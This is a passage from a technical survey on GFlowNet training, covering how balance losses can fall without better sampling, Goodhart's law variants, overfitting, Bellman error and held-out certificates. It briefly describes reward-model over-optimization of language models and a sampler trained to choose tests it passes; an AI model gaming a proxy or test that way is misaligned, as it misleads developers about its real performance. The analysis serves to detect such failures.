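The penalty doesn't have to be a square either. *Beyond Squared Error* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that other convex functions with their minimum at zero also work, and that different choices correspond to different divergences between the sampler and the target. One of these functions, Linex(1), penalizes a trajectory more for having too little flow than for having too much. In the four-object example, its average is 0.125, compared with 0.24 for the square and 0.12 for half the square. If a project switched from the square to Linex(1) halfway through, its loss curve would immediately drop by about half without any change in the sampler.

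Some training schedules also flatten the reward at the start and sharpen it gradually, which keeps early residuals small. A sampler that produces A, B, C and D equally often has a loss of 0.29 against the true rewards if $\hat Z$ is correct. If the schedule raises the rewards to the power 0.1, they become nearly equal, and the same sampler has a loss of 0.003 against this flattened target, with the total adjusted to match.

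### Dropping the reward constraint

Everything discussed so far keeps the reward in the equation. Some implementations of the variants that use reward information at intermediate steps omit it, and a short proof by Silva and colleagues shows what the sampler learns in that case.

In one such variant, the forward-looking GFlowNet, the programmer supplies a score ξ for unfinished objects. It starts at zero for the empty state $s_0$ and equals −log R(x) for a finished object x. The network learns only the remaining part of the flow, $\tilde F$, and the residual of a step is

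$$\log\frac{\tilde F(s)\,P_F(s'\mid s)}{\tilde F(s')\,P_B(s\mid s')} + \xi(s') - \xi(s)$$

Suppose that this is zero on every step.

1. Add up the steps of a trajectory τ that ends at x. The intermediate terms cancel, which leaves $\tilde F(s_0)\,P_F(\tau) = R(x)\,\tilde F(x)\,P_B(\tau\mid x)$.
2. Sum over all trajectories that end at x. The backward probabilities add up to one, so $\tilde F(s_0)\,P_\top(x) = R(x)\,\tilde F(x)$.

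The sampler therefore draws each object in proportion to $R(x)\,\tilde F(x)$. A correct implementation fixes $\tilde F(x)$ at one for every finished object. If the code doesn't fix it, the network can settle on any positive values without affecting the loss. Silva and colleagues prove the same result for a related variant, the LED-GFlowNet, which learns the step-by-step scores instead of taking them from the programmer.

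In the four-object example, let $\tilde F$ be 1, 1, ½ and 2 for A, B, C and D. The sampler then draws them in the ratio 4 : 3 : 1 : 2. This is the sampler that swapped C and D, and its loss is zero everywhere. Neither better coverage nor new test trajectories would help if the test used the same formula. The ordinary trajectory residual, with $\hat Z$ at its true value of 10, would still be −0.69 for C and 0.69 for D.

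Silva and colleagues trained unconstrained variants to generate sets, multisets and DNA sequences. On the sets and multisets, the variants found far more high-reward objects during training than a correctly constrained GFlowNet, but did not sample in proportion to the reward. Results also varied widely between runs, as expected when the loss has no unique solution.

A popular accuracy score compounded the problem by favoring the unconstrained variants. It divides the average reward of the samples by the average reward under the target and caps the result at 100%. The unconstrained variants scored 100 on every task they were tried on, while the constrained network scored 94, 81 and 97. A free factor that grows with the reward is enough to produce this. If $\tilde F(x)$ equaled R(x), the four-object sampler would draw in proportion to the squared reward, and its average reward would rise from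 3 to 3.33. Only a separate consistency measure that was not used in training exposed the error.

### Choosing runs by their loss

Developers also lower the reported loss by selecting for it. A project produces many checkpoints, settings and possible stopping points, and the loss is a convenient way to choose among them.

Part of the apparent improvement from selecting the checkpoint with the lowest estimated loss is noise. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, each with the swapped C and D and a true loss of 0.24 at equal weights. Estimates from batches of 32 trajectories will scatter around 0.24 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the lowest of the 20 will be about 0.16 on average. Re-estimating the chosen checkpoint's loss on a fresh batch would give 0.24 on average. Dall'Antonia and colleagues avoided this selection effect by fixing the length of each run in advance and reporting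 the final network.

Choosing between whole runs is riskier because runs differ in which regions they have explored. On Lei and colleagues' grid with 32 cells to a side, the samplers that had settled on one corner trained smoothly because they rarely reached another. A developer who took a smooth loss curve as a sign of success would have favored these runs, even though their error was 1.875, compared with 0.663 for the best method.

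The gap between those two scores is even larger than it looks. Lei and colleagues estimated the error from 100,000 samples on a grid of 1,048,576 cells. Nearly all the reward lies in 65,536 of those cells, and most of these should receive only one or two samples, so many are left empty by chance. Even a perfect sampler would therefore score about 0.62. The best method scored close to that minimum, as did the step-level loss at 0.674 and the sub-trajectory loss at 0.682. Sampling noise doesn't raise the score of a collapsed sampler, which gives every cell in its corner about 16 times the correct share and scores 1.875 with or without the noise.

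It is less clear why the step-level loss did so much better. Lei and colleagues suggest that it has more quantities to learn, so its policy settles more slowly and has more time to find other corners. On their RNA task, the same slowness was a disadvantage.

One of their side experiments shows how a poor setting can look good. The ceiling c in their method follows a running average of the residuals in recent batches, and they tried three ways to summarize each batch. On the larger grid, the maximum gave an error of 0.663 and the mean 0.672. The median gave 1.875, meaning the sampler had again collapsed to a single corner. Because a batch's median is never above its maximum, the median sets a lower ceiling for the same batches and thus gives a lower padded loss. Choosing the setting by that loss would therefore favor the collapsed sampler.

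Heavy padding probably explains the collapse. If a trajectory has only 1% of the flow it should have, the gradient of its squared residual with respect to the log of that flow normally has a magnitude of 9.2. With a ceiling of 0.1, padding reduces this to about 0.0002. A low ceiling therefore nearly eliminates the training signal from the rare trajectories that would have led the sampler to other corners.

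Stopping rules are also a form of selection. Lei and colleagues' algorithm stops once a bound computed from sampled residuals falls below a target, which they set at 0.01 with 95% confidence. That confidence applies to one test, and repeating the test until it passes gives it many chances to pass by luck. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance of at least one false pass is 64%. When there are too many objects to list, the algorithm tests only the high-reward objects it has already found, so it can't fail the test because of a region it never discovered. In their experiments, only the simplest environment met the target early, so the rule had little influence on the published results.

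### Which kind of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divided it into four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. The regressional variant comes from the difference between the measure and the goal, and the extremal variant comes from a relationship that changes at extreme values. In the causal variant, someone changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. In the adversarial variant, an opponent games the measure.

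The causal variant fits most of the cases above. In ordinary training, a lower loss tends to go with a better sampler because correcting the residuals improves both. Shifting the weights, padding the flows or changing the penalty lowers the loss without correcting anything. Dropping the reward constraint is the most extreme case because the loss then omits part of the error.

Picking the checkpoint with the lowest residual from 20 noisy measurements is regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much to discount a lucky score. A developer can also measure the selected checkpoint again on new trajectories.

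The collapsed grid samplers look like a case of extremal Goodhart. Over much of the range, a lower and smoother loss means a better fit, but the smoothest curves can come from samplers that have stopped finding anything new. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as especially worrying because the change in behaviour often comes with little or no warning. The grid results match that description, since nothing in the loss curve showed that the 15 corners were missing.

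All of these cases can arise without an adversary, though a developer who has to get a loss below some threshold before a release could become one. A sampler trained with the avoiding term is a borderline case, because training rewards it for choosing tests that it passes, though it doesn't intend to deceive. The error-seeking samplers that Dall'Antonia and colleagues call adversarial are the opposite of adversaries in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because they make the measure harder to satisfy.

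The cases also differ in how much harm they do. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the gap between goal and measure is very large, and that harm is more likely when the gap is long-tailed. Padding the loss of a finished sampler is useless but harmless, whereas training on the full gradient can be harmful because it drives rare objects out of the output.

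### Comparison with reward models

The best-known measurements of over-optimization come from reward models, networks that learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers train a language model to maximize this prediction, which serves as a proxy for human preferences, while limiting the model's KL divergence from its starting point to K. In 2022, Gao and colleagues compared the proxy with a "gold" reward that stood in for the true preferences. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), they found that the gold reward first grows like $\sqrt{K}$, so quadrupling K doubles the gain. Beyond some value K*, the gold reward falls while the proxy continues to rise. The 2026 paper adds that the proxy depends on a finite number M of human comparisons, so the whole curve, including K*, must depend on M too. It raises the question of how developers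 should choose K for a given M.

A reward model contains errors of its own, so enough optimization will find the answers that it scores too highly, and further optimization then makes the answers worse. Optimizing a balance residual harder is harmless as long as the training distribution stays fixed and covers every trajectory.

The remedies therefore differ. Stopping optimization early helps when the reward model is flawed. On the 100-state chain, stopping early would have left the sampler still unable to reach the far end, and training on different trajectories fixed the problem.

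Many GFlowNets have both problems, because their reward comes from a learned model. In Lei and colleagues' RNA task, a trained network predicts how strongly each sequence binds to a protein, and the reward is that prediction raised to the power 20. If the network overrates a sequence by 10%, its reward is 6.7 times too high. A sampler with a residual of zero would then produce that sequence 6.7 times too often relative to sequences the network rates correctly.

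## Overfitting to the trajectories used in training

A network can also lower its balance loss by memorizing the trajectories it trains on. It overfits when its residuals are small on those trajectories and larger on unvisited trajectories of the same kind. "The same kind" here means drawn from the same training distribution μ. A sampler that generates its own data keeps changing μ, so the comparison needs a frozen copy. With D for the set of trajectories that training used, the amount of overfitting is

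$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\delta(\tau)^2 \mid \tau \notin D\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\delta(\tau)^2 \mid \tau \in D\right]$$

A positive gap can occur without memorization. Training may miss a trajectory because the forward policy gives it too little probability, in which case its residual would be large anyway. Holding out trajectories at random before training avoids this bias.

Two other failures can look like overfitting but need different remedies.

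| Failure | Residuals on visited trajectories | Residuals on new draws from μ | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Small | Large | More distinct trajectories |
| Unreached region | Small | Small | A different training distribution |
| Limited capacity | Large | Large | A different network |

The graph network that stayed at a loss of 1.21 because it could not tell two steps apart lacked capacity. A network can also fail because its training trajectories never reach some outcomes. *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a sampler builds sets of T items chosen from W, but its training trajectories never add item 1. The share of sets without that item is 1 − T/W, which can be made as close to one as desired. A network whose training trajectories covered 90.6% of the sets still failed to learn the target,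 while one that explored with ordinary random steps succeeded. More trajectories from the restricted distribution would not have helped, because none would contain item 1.

### What encourages memorization

In the simplest form of training, each step draws a batch and computes the loss before updating the network's weights. The logged loss therefore comes from new draws and is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss under the current training distribution. It can still be low despite memorization if most new draws repeat old trajectories. Suppose 95% of a batch consists of repeats with a residual of 0 and the other 5% are new trajectories with a residual of 1. The logged loss will be 0.05, even though the squared residual is 1 on every new trajectory.

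Replay buffers remove even this partial protection. If training draws 16 trajectories per update from a fixed buffer of 1,000, it uses each trajectory about 16 times in 1,000 updates.

A small set of known rewards has a similar effect. When each reward requires a laboratory test or a long simulation, a developer may have only a fixed list of scored objects. The developer can generate training trajectories by running the backward policy from these objects, but every trajectory will end at an object on the list.

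Large networks can memorize more easily because they have many more adjustable weights than residuals to fit. Hu and colleagues point out that some combinations of weight changes in such networks can have no first-order effect on any residual under the training distribution. The same changes may alter residuals outside that distribution, so two networks with identical training losses can behave differently on trajectories not visited in training.

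### How shared construction steps counteract it

Trajectories overlap, which limits how much a network can memorize them separately. Suppose routes a and b both lead from the empty state to the same unfinished object, and routes c and d lead from there to finished objects. The policies depend only on the current state, so the residual of each complete trajectory is the sum of one term for its first half and one for its second half. It follows that

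$$\delta(bd) = \delta(bc) + \delta(ad) - \delta(ac)$$

If training brings the three residuals on the right to zero, the fourth is also zero, regardless of network size. If the three are within 0.1 of zero, the fourth is within 0.3. With 100 routes into a shared state and 100 routes out of it, there are 10,000 trajectories, and the residuals of 199 suitably chosen ones determine all the others.

This guarantee covers only new routes to objects whose rewards were used in training. Route d ends at an object that training reached through route a. For an object that training never scored, the network has to rely on the object's resemblance to others.

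Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, looked for regularities that would make this possible. They trained networks directly on the correct forward policy for a graph-building task, then repeated the training after shuffling the rewards among the graphs. In a third version, they replaced the policy with random numbers. With random numbers, the training loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, a pattern seen in networks that memorize noise. With shuffled rewards, the loss fell more slowly than with the true rewards, but it had no flat stretch. The construction steps therefore give the network something to learn even when the rewards follow no pattern. This evidence is indirect, because the curves show how easily a network fits its training data, and they show that it can eventually fit noise too.

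### Experiments with hidden objects

Atanackovic and Bengio also measured performance on unseen graphs. Their benchmark contains every graph of up to seven nodes in which each node has one of two colours, 72,296 states in total. This is small enough to compute a sampler's exact output distribution in about ten seconds. The three reward functions range from counting colours to finding groups of four connected nodes that mostly share a colour. They held out about 10% of the graphs by removing some larger graphs and everything that could be built from them.

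Networks trained on a fixed set of the remaining graphs ranked the hidden graphs well. With the trajectory-level loss, the rank correlation between probability and reward was 0.88 for the hardest reward and 0.95 and 0.96 for the other two. A network trained only to predict rewards reached 0.92, 0.98 and 0.98. Among the 100 best hidden graphs, the correlation was 0.67 for the hardest reward and 0.24 for colour counting.

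The model could rank the hidden graphs well and still give them the wrong amount of probability. Atanackovic and Bengio expected this to improve with more training data. Instead, as the training set grew, high-reward hidden graphs took a growing share of the total probability, and the training graphs were left with fairly little. They describe this as overfitting that gets worse with more data, and suspect the cause is the learned total $\hat Z$, which nothing in a fixed dataset ties to the true total.

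The four-object example shows why. If the dataset contains only A and B, with rewards 4 and 3, the training loss is zero whenever $\hat Z P(A) = 4$ and $\hat Z P(B) = 3$. Any $\hat Z$ above 7 can satisfy both equations, with the leftover probability split between C and D in any proportion. If $\hat Z$ is barely above 7, the sampler almost never produces C or D, and its total variation distance from the target is 0.3. C and D take up 99% of the output when $\hat Z$ is 700, and the distance is then at least 0.69.

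Networks trained on fixed data matched the target distribution adequately on sequences and grids, but often failed to match it on the graph tasks, even though the reward implied by their learned flows stayed reasonable. That implied reward is the flow through a graph multiplied by the probability of stopping there, so it does not depend on how often the sampler reaches the graph. In the 2025 journal version, Atanackovic and Bengio call the sensitivity to the choice of training data surprising and somewhat at odds with existing knowledge.

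The researchers hid no graphs from the networks that generated their own trajectories, so these results do not measure overfitting in ordinary training. Removing everything built from certain graphs also creates regions that training never reaches, so the errors on hidden graphs probably come from both overfitting and these unreached regions.

In *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks*, Krichel, Malkin and colleagues (2024) hid rewards from samplers during training. They used square grids with nine high-reward regions and hid about three quarters of the cells at random, from 48 of 64 on the smallest grid to 675 of 900 on the largest. They then computed the exact divergence between the sampler's output and the full target, and averaged it over seven runs.

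According to the paper's main text, training leaves out every trajectory that contains a hidden cell. That can't be quite right, because each move would then have only about a one-in-four chance of landing on a permitted cell. With two possible moves per cell, the expected number of permitted paths would halve at every step, and training could hardly leave the corner. According to a figure caption, the rule forbids only stopping in hidden cells, which is more plausible, and the sampler could then still learn from passing through them.

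The step-level loss reconstructed the hidden rewards marginally better than the trajectory-level loss. Krichel and colleagues hypothesize that learning a flow for each state helps, but say this needs testing on harder problems. A forward-looking variant, which uses reward information at intermediate steps, did best. However, every cell on this grid is a possible finished object, so this variant receives the hidden cells' rewards whenever it passes through them. Its advantage is therefore poor evidence of generalization.

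Distance from the cells seen in training also affected how well the step-level loss worked. When Krichel and colleagues prevented training from stopping beyond a certain trajectory length, the loss correctly located the missing high-reward regions in one test, but in another it did worse on the farthest cells. Leaving random gaps among visited cells is an easier test than leaving out a whole region beyond them.

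### What the generalization bounds guarantee

A generalization bound limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on the data used to fit it. Krichel and colleagues first apply a standard bound that requires the trajectories to be drawn independently from a fixed distribution and the loss to have an upper limit. They call the independence assumption unrealistic because a GFlowNet normally learns from trajectories drawn from its own changing policy.

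Their second bound drops that assumption but requires the true Z. If the squared trajectory residual never exceeds M, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{faithful}}\!\left[\delta^2\right] \le \frac{M}{\sqrt 2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{P_F}\!\left[\delta^2\right]\right)^{1/4} + \mathbb{E}_{P_F}\!\left[\delta^2\right]$$

The left side is the loss on trajectories from a faithful sampler, and the expectations on the right use trajectories from the trained network. The fourth root makes the bound very weak. If M is 100 and the network's loss on its own output is 0.01, the bound allows a loss of about 22 on the faithful sampler's trajectories. For the bound to fall below 1, the network's loss on its own output would have to be under about 0.00000004. The formula also assumes the exact expected loss is known, so it doesn't show how many training trajectories are enough.

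da Silva and colleagues obtained bounds with usable numbers by changing what they bound. Squared residuals have no upper limit, which standard theorems need, so the researchers trained on the trajectory loss but bounded a separate error score between 0 and 1. The score takes small random batches of objects and compares the sampler's relative probabilities within each batch with the target's.

The paper used 30,000 independent trajectories from a fixed distribution. Its method is PAC-Bayesian, so it gives a guarantee for networks drawn at random from a distribution over weights and adds a penalty for moving that distribution away from a starting one.

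1. They fitted the starting distribution Q on 18,000 trajectories.
2. They fitted a final distribution P on all 30,000.
3. They evaluated the bound on the 12,000 trajectories that had played no part in choosing Q.

At 95% confidence, the true score exceeds the measured one by at most $\sqrt{\eta/2}$, where

$$\eta = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) + \log(40\sqrt{12{,}000})}{12{,}000}$$

If P equals Q, the allowance is only 0.019. It rises to 0.20 when the divergence is 1,000 and to 1 when it is about 24,000, where the bound rules out nothing. A generic starting distribution can easily lead to a divergence that large, so they fitted Q to data first. The resulting bounds were below 1 on all four of their tasks (sets, multisets and two kinds of sequence), and they described these bounds as remarkably tight.

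The numbers apply to new draws from the distribution that supplied the 30,000 trajectories, but not to objects outside it. In the four-object example where every batch contains only A and B, the sampler with a learned total of 700 gets their relative probabilities exactly right, so its score is 0 even though its total variation distance is at least 0.69. The guarantee also applies to an average over randomly drawn weights, and the independence assumption excludes ordinary training. da Silva and colleagues compare their setting to a single round of training with occasional random steps.

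In *Streaming, Distributed, and Asynchronous Amortized Inference*, da Silva Henrique and Mesquita derived further bounds to find out what makes generalization difficult. One limits the KL divergence from the target to the sampler, with an allowance that can grow in proportion to trajectory length. They accordingly name the diameter of the construction graph as a key factor limiting generalization. With 20 steps, ten choices at each step, a 10% share of random steps and 30,000 trajectories, the allowance could reach 1.6 even with no penalty for fitting the weights. Computing this bound would also require trajectories from a faithful sampler, so it can help explain the difficulty but can't be used to certify a trained network.

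The proposed remedy is to train several GFlowNets on smaller parts of the construction graph, and one more to divide the flow among them. In experiments, this found high-reward objects faster and matched the target distribution more accurately than a single network. *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) shows that the method is a special case of a broader framework for combining samplers.

*Signal from Structure* (2026) instead increases the amount of training data by supplementing computed rewards with many upper bounds on rewards, which can be arbitrarily loose. On random graphs, the resulting sampler matched the target better than the other methods tested, by the same batch-based score. The paper presents this as evidence that the amount of data matters most. Extra data would be expected to help if overfitting were part of the problem, but it can also help by improving coverage.

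### The Bellman error in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a close relative of the balance residual, with better measurements of how it fails. A value function Q(s, a) predicts the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, with rewards t steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some γ below one. The Bellman equation requires this prediction to equal the immediate reward r plus γ times the predicted value of the next state and action. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides:

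$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\right]$$

It is zero everywhere only for the true value function, just as zero residuals on every trajectory imply faithful sampling. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, examined what a small Bellman error implies about the value error Δ, the difference between the predicted and true values. The two are related by

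$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right]$$

Value errors with the same sign on the two sides of the Bellman equation therefore cancel. If γ is 0.99 and every prediction is too high by 1, the Bellman error is only 0.01. If each prediction is too high or too low by 1 at random, the average absolute Bellman error is 1, although the value errors are just as large. When the average Bellman error is 1, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

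Incomplete data can also allow a wrong value function to have zero Bellman error. In a two-state example with no rewards, every true value is zero. If the dataset contains only the transition from the first state to the second, a network can assign the value C to the first state and C/γ to the second. The Bellman error on the dataset is then zero for every C, although only C = 0 is correct.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested both problems on five simulated robot-control tasks. They compared direct minimization of the Bellman error with fitted Q-evaluation, which adjusts the left side of the Bellman equation while holding the right side fixed, and periodically updates the right side. The table shows their results for the humanoid robot. The noise level controls how much the data-collecting policy differed from the policy being evaluated.

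| Noise in the data | Direct minimization: Bellman error | Direct minimization: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

The Bellman errors are mean squares, and the value errors are fractions of the average true value. As noise increased, direct minimization's Bellman error fell, but its value error rose to roughly ten times its original level. At the highest noise level, fitted Q-evaluation had almost 7,000 times the Bellman error of direct minimization but about one-sixth of its value error.

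Memorizing individual transitions can't explain this, because Fujimoto and colleagues computed both errors on separate test data. The same noisy policy collected both the training and test datasets, so the test data also lacked many of the transitions the evaluated policy would make.

Another test used a single complete trajectory of 1,000 steps for training, so no relevant transition was missing and cancellation was the most likely cause of any mismatch between Bellman error and value error. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, direct minimization had an average Bellman error of 0.41 and a value error of 23.39. Monte Carlo training, which fits the total reward actually received, had a Bellman error of 2.76 and a value error of 2.75.

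### What carries over to balance residuals

Cancellation also affects the step-level loss, which uses learned flows in place of predicted values. Step residuals can then be small even when the trajectory residual is large, as in the earlier 20-step example. Trajectory length limits this effect, much as 1/(1 − γ) limits it for value functions. The trajectory residual has no intermediate estimates that could cancel, and it is more like Monte Carlo training because it uses the final reward for comparison. A developer who trains with the step-level loss could therefore also report trajectory residuals.

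Adding the same amount to every predicted value barely changes the Bellman error, even though it makes all the predictions wrong. By contrast, a wrong $\hat Z$ shifts every trajectory residual by the same amount without changing the samples.

Incomplete data is also a problem here, as the example with only A and B showed, but it causes less error on the objects in the data than it does for value functions. A value function can fit its dataset perfectly and still be wrong by any amount on the states in that dataset. Zero residuals on A and B guarantee that the sampler produces them in the ratio 4 to 3, although their combined probability and the probabilities of everything outside the data can still be wrong.

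Fujimoto and colleagues' most reassuring result is harder to transfer to GFlowNets. When they compared only networks trained by direct minimization and tested them on data from the evaluated policy, Bellman error and value error correlated at 0.74 to 0.99. On test data with a noise level of 0.1, the correlations were negative in all five tasks. For a GFlowNet, the counterpart of data from the evaluated policy would be trajectories from a faithful sampler, which the developer doesn't have. We can't infer from the robot tasks how strong the correlation would be on the network's own trajectories.

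Fujimoto and colleagues worked with fixed datasets, to which missing transitions cannot be added, and they conclude that no metric can be free of failures under those conditions. GFlowNet developers are less constrained because they know the construction rules and can usually compute the reward for any finished object. They can therefore compute the residual on a trajectory that training never used, unless the reward depends on an expensive experiment.

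## Testing on held-out trajectories

When the reward takes little compute to evaluate, a developer can measure the residual on any number of new trajectories. How much those residuals prove depends on where the trajectories came from and whether they influenced the sampler.

### The procedure

1. Before training, write down the rule for drawing test trajectories. As Dall'Antonia and colleagues showed, an expected loss can fall because the sampler has moved away from its errors, and a test distribution chosen afterwards can have the same flaw.
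2. Write down the formula too. It should be the plain trajectory residual against the true reward, without padding, caps, weights or flattening.
3. Choose what to hold out, and keep it away from training, replay buffers and tuning decisions.
4. Train the network. Then freeze both policies and $\hat Z$, and switch off exploratory steps.
5. Draw the test trajectories, and report the largest absolute residual and the upper quantiles as well as the mean square.

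The last step matters because very different samplers can have the same mean squared residual. Suppose one sampler has a residual of 0.1 or −0.1 on each of 1,000 test trajectories, while another has 999 residuals of zero and one of −3.16. The mean square is 0.01 for both, but the second sampler generates one of the trajectories only 4% as often as it should.

A wrong $\hat Z$ shifts every residual equally, so Dall'Antonia and colleagues measure progress by the gap between the largest and smallest log ratios, which the shift doesn't affect. A developer can also correct $\hat Z$ before the test by centring the residuals on zero with a separate set of draws. In the earlier case of a faithful sampler with $\hat Z$ at 20 instead of 10, this would lower every residual from log 2 to zero.

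### What to hold out

The choice depends on the claim that the developer wants to support.

| Held out | What training must not use | Claim that small residuals support |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | Particular routes | The network balances new routes to familiar objects |
| Finished objects | Every route to the object, and its reward | The network handles unscored objects that resemble scored ones |
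| Regions | Whole neighbourhoods of objects | The network extends beyond the area it trained on |
| Data sets | Every trajectory computed for those data | The network adapts to new observations |

The claim about regions is much harder to support than the one about scattered objects, as Krichel and colleagues found when one of their samplers did worse on the farthest cells of a grid.

The last row concerns samplers that take a data set as input and produce hypotheses about it. Each data set has its own reward, target distribution and total, so new trajectories for a data set used in training test the sampler only on that data set. Even a thousand trajectories for one new data set give only one observation of how the sampler performs on new data sets.

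The developer often doesn't need to hold out trajectories during training, because they can draw new ones after freezing the sampler. Some of these will repeat training trajectories by chance. The developer should keep the repeats when estimating how faithful the sampler will be in use, since it will produce them then too, but discard them when measuring memorization.

### How test material leaks into training

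Replay buffers, which *Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks* (2026) calls a standard component of GFlowNet training, are a common source of leaks between training and test data because many of their entries can be closely related. *Local Search GFlowNets* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) fills the training data by undoing the last few steps of an existing trajectory and rebuilding from there, so the new trajectory shares all its earlier steps with the old one. The method keeps both successful and unsuccessful attempts, and draws half of each training batch from the top tenth by reward. Setting aside a random tenth of such a buffer as a test set would put near-copies on both sides of the split. It is safer to keep each trajectory on the same side as everything rebuilt from it.

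Held-out data can also leak into training when different trajectories build the same object. In the RNA tasks of Kim and colleagues, each step adds a letter to either end of the sequence, so a sequence of 14 letters can have up to 8,192 trajectories. If training uses one of them, the network has already learned from the sequence's reward, even if the developer held out the other 8,191. The developer can catch this by comparing finished objects instead of trajectories. If a sampler generates its own training data, the developer also has to block the held-out objects during training. Atanackovic and Bengio didn't do this for their self-exploring networks, and they caution that these networks may have already trained on graphs that the evaluation treats as unseen.

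Tuning also leaks information from the test set if the developer uses the test score to choose the learning rate or stopping time. The leak is worse when the developer finds a large residual on a test object and adds that object to the training data. Training will probably fix the error on that object and improve the next test score, but whatever caused the error may have caused others. Fixing known failures is sensible, but the developer then needs a new test set.

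### Why both the sampler and the target must supply trajectories

The sampler described earlier produces one object once in a million draws when it should make up 10% of the output. A test on 1,000 of the sampler's own trajectories has a 99.9% chance of missing the problem. Among 1,000 draws from the target distribution, the object would appear about 100 times, each time with a large negative residual.

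Conversely, draws from the target can miss an error that the sampler's own draws reveal. Suppose 10% of a sampler's output consists of objects whose combined probability under the target is one millionth, and the sampler produces all other objects in the right proportions. If $\hat Z$ has settled 11% above the true total, the residual is zero on all the other objects. Draws from the target would almost never contain the overproduced objects, but about 100 of 1,000 draws from the sampler would. In both cases the total variation distance is about 0.1.

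The residual is computed on a trajectory, but a draw from the target is only a finished object $x$. Running the backward policy from $x$ and reversing its steps gives a trajectory $\tau$. The probability of drawing $x$ and then getting $\tau$ this way is $\pi(x)\,P_B(\tau \mid x)$, which is also the probability that a faithful sampler with that backward policy would follow $\tau$.

The same device can check a single object. Deleu writes the forward probability of a trajectory in terms of its residual, and summing over all routes to x gives

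$$P_\top(x) = \frac{R(x)}{\hat Z}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_B(\cdot \mid x)}\!\left[e^{\delta(\tau)}\right]$$

In the earlier example of an object with two routes, the backward policy assigned them 90% and 10%, and the residuals were −0.59 and 1.61. The average of $e^{\delta}$ is 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5 = 1, so the sampler produces the object at the right rate even though neither residual is zero. A developer worried about one particular hypothesis can use this formula without any draws from the target. But good results on a few chosen objects are weak evidence about the rest. Deleu points out that training could put all of the network's capacity into balancing the trajectories that lead to one object.

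Using both sources also removes the unknown coverage ratio C from Hu and colleagues' bound. If half of the test distribution comes from the sampler and half from the target, C is at most $2/c_\nu$, and the symmetric KL divergence is at most twice the root-mean-square residual. For a root-mean-square residual of 0.1, the bound is 0.2, which the earlier table gave only for ideal coverage.

This still requires the exact mean square under the test distribution. Hu and colleagues warn that good coverage alone doesn't justify replacing it with a sample average. Squared residuals have no upper limit, so a trajectory too rare to appear in the sample could dominate the true mean.

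### A certificate from 2,000 trajectories

Lei and colleagues avoid the problem by using the largest residual in the sample instead of the average. Their certificate needs m trajectories from the target and n from the sampler, all independent. If no absolute residual among them exceeds c, then with confidence 1 − 2α

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_\top,\pi) \;\le\; e^{2c} - 1 + \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{m} + \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{n}$$

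For the proof, call a trajectory bad if its absolute residual exceeds c. Let ε be the probability that a trajectory drawn from the target is bad, and η the probability that one drawn from the sampler is bad.

1. The chance that m draws from the target contain no bad trajectory is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If ε were larger than log(1/α)/m, this chance would be below α. The same argument limits η to log(1/α)/n, and the probability that either limit fails is at most 2α.
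2. On every good trajectory, the front count is at least $e^{-c}$ times the back count. Summing over the good trajectories shows that $\hat Z$ is at least $e^{-c}(1-\varepsilon)$ times the true total.
3. The sampler therefore gives each good trajectory at most $e^{2c}/(1-\varepsilon)$ times its correct probability. Its total excess on good trajectories is at most $e^{2c} - 1 + \varepsilon$.
4. The excess on bad trajectories is at most η. The total variation distance between the two trajectory distributions equals the total excess, and grouping trajectories by finished object cannot increase it.

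Suppose all residuals are at most 0.05 on 1,000 trajectories from each source. For 95% confidence, α is 0.025. The residual part of the bound is 0.105 and each sampling term is 0.0037, so the total variation distance is at most about 0.113. Doubling the number of trajectories would lower the bound by less than 0.004, because nearly all of the bound comes from the residuals.

The developer doesn't have to choose c in advance, since step 1 also works when c is the largest residual in the sample. But then a single trajectory can make the bound useless, because if one of the 2,000 has a front count more than 42% above its back count, c passes 0.35 and the bound exceeds 1. At that value of c, the deterministic bound for the case where every residual is small would still be about 0.5.

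Lei and colleagues also give a version that pads large residuals, as their training method does, and describe it as consistently tighter. Padding helps only when the worst residuals are negative. If all sampled residuals lie between −0.3 and 0, it lowers the residual part from 0.82 to about 0.70. If the residual with the largest absolute value is positive, the best choice is not to pad, and the two versions give the same bound.

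### How many clean draws are enough

The first step of the proof also gives the sample size needed to rule out a given fraction of bad trajectories. If the fraction is f, the chance that m draws all look clean is $(1-f)^m$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$m = \frac{\log 20}{-\log(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

If about 3,000 draws are all clean, we can rule out a bad fraction of one in a thousand or more at 95% confidence. Testing both sources at a joint confidence of 95% takes slightly more draws from each.

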